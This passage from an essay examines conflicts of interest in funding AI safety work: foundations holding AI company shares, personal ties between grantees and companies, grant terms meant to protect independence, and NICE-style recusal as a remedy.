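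The other danger is that donors and grantees treat the companies more leniently. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of a company's shares and is considering a $5 million test of the company's filter. If there is a 10% chance that the test reveals a flaw that cuts the share price by 5%, the foundation's expected loss on its shares is $5 million. The test effectively costs it twice as much as it would cost a funder without shares. Paying to improve the filter carries no such expected loss and might raise the share price.

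Personal ties can matter as much as shareholdings. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving to Anthropic after more than six years at Open Philanthropy, where he had led research into risks from advanced AI. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that the listing has enriched a group of Anthropic employees who support effective altruism or are curious about it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. A grantee who hopes for a job or another grant may soften a criticism without being asked, though none of this proves that a particular grant was biased.

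Loi and colleagues go further and say that research on long-term risks suits the companies because it doesn't threaten present profits. That is plausible for the mathematicians' theorem, but much less so for proposals to pause training or block a release, which could cost a company far more than a discrimination audit.

Some funders try to protect grantees' independence through grant terms. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, which can spend the money as they see fit and use any AI tool or none. That removes pressure to use OpenAI's products, but a grantee that publicly criticised OpenAI might still worry about its next grant.

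Applying NICE's rule on shareholdings strictly could exclude the main donors and many of the people who know the field best. A funder could instead let them give evidence and leave the decision to others, as NICE does with specialists who have ties to a manufacturer. This matters most when a grant pays to test a company in which the donor owns shares. The donor could put the money for such tests into a separate fund in advance and let people with no stake in the company choose the testers and publish the results.
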